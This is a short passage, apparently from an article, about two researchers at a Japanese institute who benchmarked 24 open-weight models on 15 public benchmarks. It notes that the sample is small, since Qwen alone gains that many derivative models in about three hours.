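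Open weights allowed Han and Takahashi, two researchers at a Japanese institute, to run 15 public benchmarks on other people's models and publish the comparison. The largest limit of their work is that it covered only 24 models, counting the originals, when Qwen alone gains that many derivatives in about three hours.
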